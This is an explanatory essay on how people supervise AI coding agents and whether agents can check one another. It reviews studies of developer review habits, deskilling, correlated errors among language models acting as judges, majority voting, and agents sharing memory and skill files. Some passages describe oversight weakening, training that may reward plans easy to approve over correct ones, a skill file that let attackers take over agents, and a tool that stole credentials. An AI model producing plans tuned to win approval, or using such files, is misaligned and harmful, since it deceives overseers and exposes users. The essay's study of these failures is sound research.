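The agent opens the files that handle the checkout, and a log lists them. The language model then converts the text of the request and the files into long series of numbers. Somewhere in this processing, it interprets "orders" as the total including delivery. The developer can't read the numbers and may never learn that other readings were possible. Many agents also display their reasoning in words, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that these words don't always reflect what caused the agent's actions.

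The agent then proposes, in English, to apply the discount when the order total is over £100 and to add a test. The developer agrees, because this sounds like the request. The agent edits the code and displays a diff, a list of the lines it has removed and added. Its test checks that goods worth £96, plus £6 for delivery, cost £91.80 after the discount. The test passes, and the developer approves the change. The shop now takes £10.20 off an order that should have had no discount.

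The test could not catch the mistake because the agent based both the code and the test on the same reading of the request. This is a common-cause failure, like the check on Emirates flight 407 that compared two sets of speeds from the same laptop. The mistake was visible in the diff, where a line added the delivery charge before comparing the total with 100.

On the *Palau*, nearly every intermediate result was visible or audible, although nobody could see the plotter's private reasoning either. The agent probably leaves a fuller written record than the sailors did. But the plotter had to handle the bearing to draw a line, so he checked it as part of his own job. For the developer, checking the log, the reasoning and the diff is a separate task, which is easy to skip because the work will get done without it.

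### What developers look at

To find out how much of this record people use, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). The table compares their answers with what a person could have inspected.

| Representational state | What a person can inspect | What the developers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Request and standing instructions | All of it | They wrote and revised requests, but some left the agent's settings at their defaults |
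| Files opened and commands run | A log | They rarely watched it |
| Processing inside the model | Nothing directly | |
| Reasoning in words | The text, which may not match the processing | Most skipped or skimmed it |
| Plan | All of it | They discussed and corrected it, and often took it as a guide to what the agent then did |
| Edits to the code | Every changed line | Some read every line, others made spot checks |
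| Test results | All of them | They relied on these heavily, sometimes instead of reading the code |
| Final summary | All of it | They skimmed it for anything odd |

How much the developers checked depended on the job. One approved every line of serious work, because colleagues would rely on the developer in meetings to know exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. A third had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month before. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

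Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the amount of material developers have to review. Reviewing takes a lot of work, partly because an agent that fixes one fault may change something elsewhere, so the developer has to read everything again. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, when these developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which produce less to review than longer ones.

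Developers seem to put the attention they save on reviewing into planning. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also found that they concentrate their effort on planning to reduce the supervision needed later. In *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), Catalan, Monderin and colleagues watched four engineers use an agent to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. All four were attentive during planning, but two looked away from the screen while the agent worked. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could explain what the first one did. Four people are too few to generalize from, and an engineer doesn't necessarily need to know the number of functions. But the pattern matches what the interviewed developers described.

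*Hedwig* (2026), which describes a tool for supervising agents, includes a survey of 21 experienced agent users. Twelve worried about losing their own understanding of the code, and 13 about subtle bugs that pass review. Yet 11 wanted the agent to check in with them only at key milestones.

### The argument that oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at it. Like Bainbridge, they think that people lose the skill to recognise a mistake when they no longer do the work. Frequent requests for permission also cause "approval fatigue", in which people approve them without really considering them.

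Mitchell and colleagues add that this could affect the agents too. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' reactions. If a tired supervisor approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and the company counts the approval as a success, training may favour plans that are easy to approve over plans that are right. The next supervisor would then find less to object to. They call this a potential feedback loop but do not measure it in a deployed system.

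They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, but reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to learn their weaknesses. They also respond to the suggestion that better logs and explanations would solve the problem, arguing that people seldom study explanations closely and that explanations can be wrong.

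The weak point of the argument is its claim of decline over time. The interviews with developers reveal shortcuts, but not whether the same people were more careful a year earlier. Mitchell and colleagues also cite brain recordings that found weaker connectivity in people writing essays with ChatGPT, but weaker connectivity during a writing task doesn't show a lost ability to supervise. The evidence that people fail to gain knowledge of work an AI does for them is considerably stronger than the evidence that they lose skills they already had.

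### Understanding code one has just produced

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short piece of code alone and another with an AI chatbot. For a third task, the participants only read the description. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces of code and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them. The participants hadn't known this test was coming.

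Participants found 88.5 per cent of the errors in code they wrote themselves, 80 per cent in code they produced with the chatbot, and 66.9 per cent in the unfamiliar code. Memory seems to explain much of the difference. Participants said they found 59 per cent of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, but only 34 per cent of those in the AI-assisted code. They also tested their own code and the AI-assisted code about equally, so they did not make up for their weaker understanding of the latter with extra checks.

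The chatbot saved them about ten minutes of programming on average, but they then spent 30 seconds longer searching for errors. For a single short task, the time saved easily outweighs the extra searching and the missed errors. The tradeoff might be worse for a large program that people have to maintain for years, but the experiment didn't test that.

The loss of knowledge was larger when an agent wrote the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students with the agent built more accurate pages in less time, but did much worse on questions about what their code contained and how it worked.

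The students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better, apparently because they started from better code. Among students whose first pages were equally good, the former agent users did worse. So good code partly compensated for poor understanding. Both experiments used AI models from 2025, which are well behind current ones. A stronger agent would make fewer mistakes for people to find, but it would give them less reason to read the code.

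Remembering code is only part of understanding it, but it gives a clue about when the gap arises. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI help scored 89 per cent on a programming task, while students without it scored 69 per cent. On a quiz immediately afterwards, the AI group scored 41 per cent and the others 53 per cent. Two days later, the scores were 39 and 52 per cent. Both groups had forgotten very little, so the AI group scored lower because they had taken in less to begin with, not because they forgot faster.

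### Learning a skill with help

Understanding one program is different from learning a skill that carries over to the next. Experiments on learning such skills have produced conflicting results, even on the direction of the effect.

In Liu and colleagues' *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved 15 fraction problems. The researchers randomly gave 191 of them an AI assistant for some of the problems, and typing "answer?" was enough to get a solution. Everyone solved the rest unaided. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares such studies, reports that across all of Liu and colleagues' trials, which had 1,222 participants, people who had used AI did about 0.42 standard deviations worse afterwards. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 34th.

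As the title suggests, people probably gave up sooner once they were used to getting answers. A few assisted problems can hardly have erased what adults know about fractions.

In Contractor and Reyes's supervised experiment with 211 people, also described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, roughly a move from the middle to the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later. Fan and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT improved the essays of their 117 participants but had no detectable effect on their learning. In a longer study of 120 people by Barcaui (2025), those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test after 45 days.

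The kind of help people ask for may explain some of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes found the gains mainly among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while Liu and colleagues found the losses mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who wanted to learn may have asked for explanations. The logic-puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same problem. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked, but weaker solvers may have asked more often.

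*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that results like these don't establish lasting skill loss, and mentions a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues that detected no loss after the help ended. Researchers need to study experts at work over months to learn whether they lose old skills.

### Endoscopists with and without AI

The best evidence so far comes from colonoscopy. Doctors pass a camera through the large bowel and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can analyze the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. A widely used measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

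*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced it in late 2021. The date of the examination determined whether AI was used. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, the share of patients in whom they found adenomas fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients.

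The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Over the same period, Poland suspended its national screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Some of the doctors may have been busier, and the patients may have differed in ways the records don't capture.

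In the 734 examinations with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients. This was better than without AI in the same months, but below the 28.4 per cent they had found before AI was introduced. The difference from the earlier rate was not statistically significant after adjustment. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, one would expect the rate with AI to be at least as high as the earlier rate. Either their own searching had declined even when the AI was helping, or part of the fall had nothing to do with AI.

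A Norwegian trial found that using AI had no lasting effect on how often doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres, a measure that doesn't require laboratory results. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI.

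| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of two or three, so a fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is possible. The experienced doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

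The two studies could both be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. That would fit a lapse in attention better than a loss of skill, and it would be less worrying for a hospital that has to manage without the system for a month. But the lapse could still affect patients examined on days when the AI was off only temporarily.

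Direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI is still limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found it in only one study, the Polish one.

### Does the knowledge move up a level?

People often reply to these worries that they don't need to keep the old knowledge, because their job now is to specify the work and judge the result. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe developers becoming managers whose main skills are design, critique and review. One of their interviewees would be happy never to look at the code again, as long as people took full responsibility for the tests.

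Programmers have made a similar move before. A program called a compiler turns their readable code into the numerical instructions that a processor runs, so few programmers can write those instructions themselves. Hardly anyone thinks they have stopped understanding their work. But a programming language has precise rules, so the code largely determines what the program should do. An English request leaves many more choices to the agent, and someone has to notice those choices before they can judge them. One interviewee pointed out that an agent could solve a problem in "thousands of ways" and might choose one way in the morning and another a few hours later.

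People can most easily judge work they can no longer do when they can check the result without knowing how it was produced. The engineers in Catalan and colleagues' study could open the finished spreadsheet and see whether it contained the right data. In the invented case of the discount, a shop manager who has never programmed could find the mistake by placing a trial order for £96 of goods. The manager knows about delivery charges and what the discount is for. This is also knowledge of the work, at a higher level, and it may be more useful here than the ability to write the code.

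This doesn't work for faults the judge wouldn't think to look for. The shop manager would probably not ask whether a stranger could read customers' addresses, or whether the page would still work with 10,000 visitors. People who have built such systems know these things go wrong, much as the navigators who had once taken bearings knew how people misread them. Judging whether a result is wrong is also easier than finding out why. A manager can reject the discount, but if the agent's next three attempts also fail, somebody needs to read the code.

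The experiments suggest that skill in doing the work still helps people judge it. In Oertel and colleagues' study, people who rated themselves one point higher in programming on a five-point scale needed about 37 per cent less time to find each error. People with more years of professional experience tended to search slightly more slowly. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students who did better on a quiz about web programming understood their code better, whether or not they had used the agent. But everyone in these studies could still program to some extent, so the results don't show how well a person would judge code after ten years of only supervising.

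Employers may also find it hard to see who still has the knowledge. Students who knew more about web programming produced better pages when they used the chatbot, but weak and strong students produced pages of about the same quality when they used the agent. A company that looked only at finished work would not know which of them could take over if the agent failed, or teach a newcomer what to look for.

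### What seems to help

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies, including compulsory breaks and planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. They don't test any of these, and the evidence from other sources is uneven.

Some evidence supports adding deliberate friction to AI systems. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which Mitchell and colleagues draw on, people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when the system made them think first, for example by having them commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. Participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best. The experiment measured single decisions, so it doesn't establish that friction preserves skill or that it would work during hours of supervising an agent.

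People may also remember more if they know they will need the knowledge later. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, with 172 participants each, in which people who stored information outside their heads did a task better but remembered less of the information. When participants had to rely on the external store but knew that a memory test was coming, this memory loss almost disappeared. A company could create a similar expectation by having developers explain a change to a colleague before it goes live, though the experiments did not involve programming.

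Closer review is a less certain remedy. In Balepur and colleagues' study, the seven students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time answered 78 per cent of the questions about their code correctly, compared with 62 per cent for the six who let edits through automatically. But the careful reviewers also knew more about web programming at the start, and they still understood their code less well than the average student who wrote theirs with the chatbot's help. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) adds that the time developers spend looking at code doesn't show that they understood it.

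Regular practice without AI is perhaps the most obvious remedy, and airlines and hospitals could organise it fairly easily, but it may not be enough. After the AI arrived, the Polish endoscopists still did 47 per cent of their examinations without it, and their detection rate fell in those examinations. If the AI caused the fall, working without it almost half the time did not prevent the decline. Those examinations were routine work, though, and practice with feedback on what the doctor had missed might do better.

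## Can AI agents check one another as a crew does?

If the people who supervise AI agents lose track of the work, other agents might be able to check it. Developers already build multi-agent systems, in which agents divide a task and pass results to one another. For example, one agent might write a program, a second review it and a third test it. This resembles the redundancy of a ship's crew, whose members had done one another's jobs and could hear when a number was wrong. But a second checker is useful only if it notices errors that the first one misses. Hutchins used computer simulations to study how a group can lose that advantage by communicating too much.

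### Hutchins's communicating networks

Hutchins published the simulations in *The Social Organization of Distributed Cognition* (1991) and in chapter 5 of *Cognition in the Wild*. Each simulated person is a small network whose nodes represent hypotheses. Each node has an activation, a number representing how strongly the person accepts that hypothesis. Compatible hypotheses raise each other's activation, and incompatible ones lower it. The network starts with some expectations, receives evidence, and adjusts until it settles into a consistent interpretation.

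Even a single network is prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against its first interpretation. Hypotheses that are active early support one another and suppress their rivals, so later evidence against them has little effect.

Hutchins then connected several networks, so that an active node in one raised the activation of the matching node in the others. He called the strength of these connections persuasiveness. According to Smart, Sycara and Richardson, in *Exploring the Dynamics of Collective Cognition*, networks that communicated from the outset usually showed a more extreme bias than isolated ones. Each network had to fit its neighbours' interpretations as well as the evidence, and those interpretations often outweighed the evidence. As Hutchins raised the persuasiveness, the networks quickly settled in groups on one interpretation or another and then hardly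 responded to further evidence, according to passages from the book in *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (2020).

Smart and Shadbolt (2012), in *Dynamics of Team Sensemaking*, built a similar simulation small enough to follow in full. Four networks classified an animal as a cat or a bird. All four initially favored a bird, but most of the evidence they received, such as signs of fur, pointed to a cat. In one condition the networks never communicated, and in another they shared all their beliefs at every step.

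| Network | Evidence for a cat | Evidence for a bird | Verdict without communication | Verdict with constant communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | Cat | Bird |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | Cat | Bird |
| C | 0.7 | 0.2 | Undecided | Bird |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | Bird | Bird |

Timing mattered as much as frequency. When the networks communicated only during the first five of 30 steps, they quickly agreed on a bird. Communicating only from step 16 to step 20 led to much the same verdicts as not communicating at all.

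The starting activations may explain this result. Across the four networks, the evidence adds up to 1.7 for a cat and 0.7 for a bird, but each network also began with an activation of 0.5 for "bird", which adds up to 2.0. The networks don't record where a belief came from, so the same unsupported expectation counts as further support when the others pass it on. By step 16, networks A and B had already settled on a cat.

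Sharing evidence instead of conclusions helped a little. When the networks constantly shared only their conclusions, network A ended at 0.82 for a bird and −0.32 for a cat. When they shared only their beliefs about features such as fur and feathers, network A ended at 0.46 and 0.04, which is still wrong but much less certain.

Late communication preserved the disagreement but did not give the group the right answer either, since network D still favoured a bird. Hutchins thought a group could easily produce a variety of interpretations if its members differed in their knowledge, evidence or expectations and didn't communicate too richly. The group still needs a way to choose between them.

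Shalizi, a critic of the book, wrote in *Naval Collective Intelligence* that these models "really do nothing for the argument". They don't show how often real crews behave this way. Hutchins does cite some similar evidence from people. In a 1982 report by Buckhout, groups of witnesses described a crime suspect more completely than individuals did but also added more false details. The simulations are most useful for showing how several checkers can agree confidently for a reason unrelated to the evidence.

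### What a shared cause costs

Suppose three checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same error with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that 30 per cent of each checker's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as an ambiguous instruction that they all read the same way. Then all three miss 3 per cent of errors together, and each misses another 7 per cent independently. The joint rate is about

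0.03 + 0.07³ ≈ 0.0303, or 3 per cent.

The joint miss rate of 3 per cent is 30 times the rate for independent checkers, though still lower than the 10 per cent that a single checker misses. Adding more checkers of the same kind hardly helps, because even a hundred would miss the same 3 per cent. If only 5 per cent of the misses had a shared cause, the joint rate would be about 0.6 per cent, still six times the independent rate.

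Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. It is the default way to model common-cause failure in safety standards such as IEC 61508, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026).

The problem is older than language models. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later theorists explained that some inputs are hard for everyone, so programs can fail together even if they share no code. People can also fail together, as when the whole team on the *Palau* forgot the deviation term. But AI agents often share much more than a hard problem, including training data and sometimes the same model.

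### How far do models' errors coincide?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. On another set of questions, mostly with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models chose the same wrong answer in 42 per cent of the cases where both were wrong, compared with about 13 per cent for random choice.

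Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Current models are well ahead of those in this study and make fewer mistakes on such questions. But if the pattern holds, their remaining mistakes will coincide more often.

This matters when one model grades another. When Kim and colleagues used some models as judges, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. An agent reviewing another's work could fail in the same way.

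A further set of studies estimates how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. If *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, Ghanem and Al-Bander give the effective number as

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which made them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more similar judges could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independence would predict less than one. In about half of those shared mistakes, the judges saw a contradiction where the answer key had none.

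Some of the overlap may come from the tests. If the answer key is wrong, models that are right will appear to make the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions, shared misconceptions and biases from training as possible reasons why GPT-4.1 and several Claude models gave some of the same confident wrong answers.

Using different models makes agents less likely to fail together, but it doesn't make their failures independent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured an association of 0.92 between the failures of agents that shared a model. If we treat that as a correlation, two such agents are equivalent to only 1.04 independent ones. Switching one agent to a different model reduced the association in all six comparisons, while the choice of vendor made no consistent difference. A study by Ron and colleagues, described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*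 (2026), found that mixing models made joint failures less common, but reliability improved by less than half of what independence would predict.

Superficial differences between agents do less to make their errors independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges with different models and prompts were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

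A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5 per cent of the questions correctly, while a vote of all 15 got only 84.3 per cent right. When models were wrong about a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so the study concludes that the collective "knows" the answer but cannot recover it by voting.

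That is a loose use of "knows". If each question had four options, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7 per cent of the time. At most, the group held the information in the weakest sense, as the *Royal Majesty*'s bridge did when one of its two receivers showed the right position.

### What a vote can repair

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that gives some of the best evidence that AI agents can make up for one another's errors. Their system looks up the official hazard warnings for a chemical. One agent finds the regulator's page, a second captures it as images, and a third reads the warning codes. The researchers used three copies of the third agent, each running a different model, and kept every code that a majority reported. They ran the system ten times on each of nine chemicals.

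| Reader | Runs with a wrong list of codes |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model | 30 of 90 |
| Majority vote | 1 of 90 |

The vote removed 36 of the 37 individual errors. It did well on two of the five abilities, acting correctly and catching errors, without anyone looking at the results. But it was no better than GPT-5-mini alone. Voting is most useful when nobody knows in advance which model is best, because it protects against choosing a bad one.

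The result was also partly luck. Gemini's errors all came from one chemical, and Qwen's came from three others. All four were among the seven chemicals, out of nine, that had more than one warning code. If each model had failed on the same number of chemicals, chosen at random from those seven, the chance of no overlap would still have been four in seven. So the experiment is only weak evidence that their errors were independent.

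The vote's one failure happened after Gemini's server stopped responding. The system's fallback rule then required the two remaining models to agree, so when one of them omitted a code, the system dropped it. The crew of the *Palau*, by contrast, reorganised the work when the ship lost its gyrocompass. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest passing disagreements to a human reviewer, but did not test this.

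They also estimate that the group would lose most of its advantage over the middle model if the voting step failed 5 per cent of the time, so that step needs testing as well as the agents.

Tripling the last agent also cannot correct a mistake made earlier. If the first agent opens the page for the wrong chemical, all three readers can read it perfectly and agree on the wrong codes. The experiment could not test this, because the researchers gave the readers saved copies of the right pages. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates the problem with a group of three reviewers that approves an action if two of them agree. The group approved 0.4 per cent of unsafe actions when its inputs were sound, and 99.6 per cent after a fault in what all three observed.

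That figure follows almost directly from the assumptions. The simulated fault misled each reviewer about 94 per cent of the time, so at least two out of three will be wrong about 99 per cent of the time, and a majority vote does slightly worse than one reviewer. The officers on the *Royal Majesty* had the same problem when they compared the radar map with GPS positions, because both relied on the same receiver.

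Other failures come from how agents work together. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts observed failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. More reviewers might help with inadequate checking, but not when the design gives the agents the wrong task.

A vote also does less than a crew to prevent repeated mistakes. Qwen made the same kind of omission in all ten runs for each of the three chemicals it got wrong. The vote discarded the mistake in 29 of those 30 runs, but the system had no step for finding out why it happened or telling the model about it. The experienced quartermaster who corrected a novice's course was also teaching the novice to avoid the mistake next time.

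### Memory files and skills

To learn from corrections, agents need somewhere to keep them. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and an agent usually relies on written files to carry information from one session to the next. Chen, Guan and colleagues (*When AI Agents Learn from Each Other*, 2026) spent a month observing websites built for agents to exchange messages. The largest, Moltbook, had 167,963 registered agents at the time. Many agents kept a file of lasting lessons, daily logs, notes on their tools, and skill files, which are reusable instructions that other agents can install.

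Chen and colleagues describe one case that looks like adaptation to something unexpected. An agent found that a shared skill file could let an attacker take control of agents that used it, and posted a detailed warning. Within 24 hours another agent had built and shared a tool for checking such files, and others suggested improvements. The agents also passed on ordinary working methods, such as a way of testing software whose output varies from run to run.

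Skill files could make it much easier to train successors, because an agent can install a skill at once, whereas a sailor needed a long series of jobs to become a plotter. But the evidence that this works is thin. One researcher coded the observations, all the researchers ran agents of their own, and some of the posts may have come from people. Nobody tested whether agents performed better after installing a skill, or whether the checking tool caught anything. The agents also still had human owners, and in one discussion the community agreed that an agent should alert its owner immediately about money, safety or anything irreversible, and leave the rest until morning.

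An older simulation shows how written records alone could train successors. In *Learning in the Cultural Process*, Hutchins and Hazlehurst (1990) simulated "citizens" that had to learn how the phase of the moon predicts the tides. Each citizen observed the moon and tide on a limited number of days and studied one record left by the previous generation. It then wrote its own record, produced one newcomer and died. The newcomer started with random connections and inherited learning only through the records. According to UC San Diego's *Computational demonstrations of cognitive processes that transcend the boundaries of individual agents*, after enough generations such a system can produce individuals with abilities that none could acquire in a single lifetime.

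The simulated citizens had some advantages over agents that share files. Every generation checked the records against the real moon and tides. The researchers could also make newcomers more likely to choose records by citizens who had learned the task well. On Moltbook, agents had reputation points, which may reflect popularity more than whether a skill works. One skill described as a weather tool stole passwords and other credentials.

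Memory files can also preserve mistakes. One agent posted that rereading its own files had led it to reconstruct events that had not happened. In *Workflow as Knowledge*, Quinto, Rozzi and Zanitti (2026) propose a more careful record, which would store the information a model had when it made each judgement and keep those judgements separate from results that a program computed by fixed rules. Someone who asked "How do you know?" months later could then see what a decision depended on. The proposal is untested, and Quinto and colleagues acknowledge that keeping a record doesn't make it accurate.

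Sharing memory also makes it harder for agents to check one another. If a reviewer reads the same lessons file as the agent whose work it reviews, both start with the same expectations, like the four networks that were all biased toward a bird. A wrong lesson can then mislead the whole team. The simulations suggest that it would partly help to have the reviewer examine the original evidence and record a verdict before reading the other agent's notes. As a similar safeguard, the Navy had a second team plot the ship's position by radar. A reviewer with a different model and its own source of evidence would be better still. Some tasks can be checked without a language model, as when a program verifies a mathematical proof line by line.

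## Can a group know what none of its members knows?

A panel of AI models can contain the right answer to a question without being able to pick it out. Groups of people are sometimes in the same position, and philosophers disagree about whether such a group knows the answer. Everyday speech doesn't settle the matter, because people who say that a government knew about a flood risk usually mean that some minister or official knew. It is harder to say whether a group knows something when none of its members does.

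In Hutchins's account of the fix cycle on the *Palau*, the plotter knows the ship's position once he has drawn the lines, and anyone else at the chart table can see it. Philosophers often cite the *Palau* as a group that knows something none of its members knows, but this account doesn't support that. Hiller and Randall (2022), for example, write in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge* that no member of the crew knows the ship's location, although the crew as a whole does. A better test case has to keep the finished result from everyone who worked on it.

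### Two halves of a proof

The philosopher Alexander Bird devised a case of this kind, which Kallestrup (2022), in *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited*, retells. A physicist and a mathematician want to prove a conjecture, *q*. The physicist tries to show that another claim, *p*, is true. The mathematician tries to prove that if *p* is true, *q* must be true as well. Each will send the finished half to an assistant, who already has the last part of the paper:

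*p*; if *p*, then *q*; therefore *q*.

The assistant publishes the paper if and only if both halves arrive. Suppose, for example, that *p* is the claim that the atoms of a certain crystal form a particular pattern, and *q* is the claim that the crystal splits a beam of light in two. The physicist knows that the crystal has the pattern but not what follows from it, while the mathematician knows that a crystal with the pattern would split the beam but not that this crystal has it. They have no other contact with each other or with the assistant, so when the paper appears, neither of them knows that the proof is complete.

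If the assistant read both halves and drew the conclusion, one person would know *q* after all. Kallestrup weakens the example by having the assistant deliberately take the last logical step. It works better if the assistant only checks that two envelopes have arrived.

On the simplest account, a group knows something when all or most of its members do, so this team doesn't know *q*. But counting members can also give a group contradictory beliefs. In *When Do Groups Know*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, Jennifer Lackey, Bird's main critic, describes 99 prison guards who all know that only three inmates could be planning an escape. A third of the guards have good evidence that only Alan is planning one, a third that only Bart is, and a third that only Chris is. All 99 therefore believe that someone is planning an escape, yet for each inmate, 66 guards believe that he isn't. If a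 group believes whatever most of its members believe, this one believes both that someone is planning an escape and that nobody is.

Lackey therefore requires that some of the members with authority over the matter have a justified belief about it, and that the members' grounds fit together. The guards fail the second requirement, and the proof team fails the first because nobody in it believes *q* on good grounds. By this standard, the team is only in a position to know *q*, however good the proof is.

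Kallestrup thinks the team does know. People know their own birthdays while asleep, so knowing something doesn't require thinking about it at the time. It is enough that the fact is readily available. The two researchers set out to prove *q*, and a single exchange of messages would let them put the halves together.

But ease of retrieval can't be the whole explanation, as another of Lackey's cases shows. One police officer knows that a seven-year-old, Jimmy Smith, is missing. A second, who lives next door to Jimmy, knows that he went out in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt. A third saw a child of that age in such a T-shirt walking through a park with a man. They could work out in one conversation that the child in the park was probably Jimmy, but it would be odd to say that the police department already knows this. The researchers have a stronger claim to knowing something as a group because they arranged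 in advance for their halves to be combined.

Hiller and Randall draw the same lesson from their version of the case, in which every officer must file reports with a central computer that combines them, turns on a light and prints the result. A clerk carries the printout to the mayor without looking at it. Hiller and Randall hold that the department now knows where Jimmy probably is, although nobody in it does. If the computer has broken down without anyone noticing, the department doesn't know, even though every officer has the same thoughts as before. They also conclude that what a group knows can depend on its devices as well as on its members' minds.

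In their most appealing example, a thousand people each memorise a different thousand digits of pi, together covering the first million, and a sheet of paper lists whose digits come where. To find digit 345,678, the society would ask its 346th member for the 678th digit they had learned. Reciting all the digits at one per second would take about eleven and a half days. No member knows the whole sequence or could learn it. If somebody destroyed the list, each person would still know the same digits, but the society could no longer put them in order. This is quite a convincing case of group knowledge in the competence sense of "know".

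### Does the team need a mind of its own?

Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* (2015), argues that people read too much into the word "we". Four people can truthfully say "we lifted a piano" although none of them could have done it alone. The sentence has two readings:

separately: for each of us, there was a lifting that this person did;

together: there was one lifting that each of us helped to do.

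On both readings, the only lifters are the four individuals, and the group is not a fifth. Similarly, "We proved *q*" means that there was one proof and each person contributed to it.

Ludwig objects to a common argument for group minds, which says that if one person would have needed intelligence to solve a problem, a group that solves it has intelligence too. He points out that the same reasoning would turn the four people with the piano into an extra agent. He also imagines a problem that takes three lifetimes to solve, with each person starting where the last one stopped. They solved it together, but they were never alive at the same time, so there was never a moment when the group could have been thinking.

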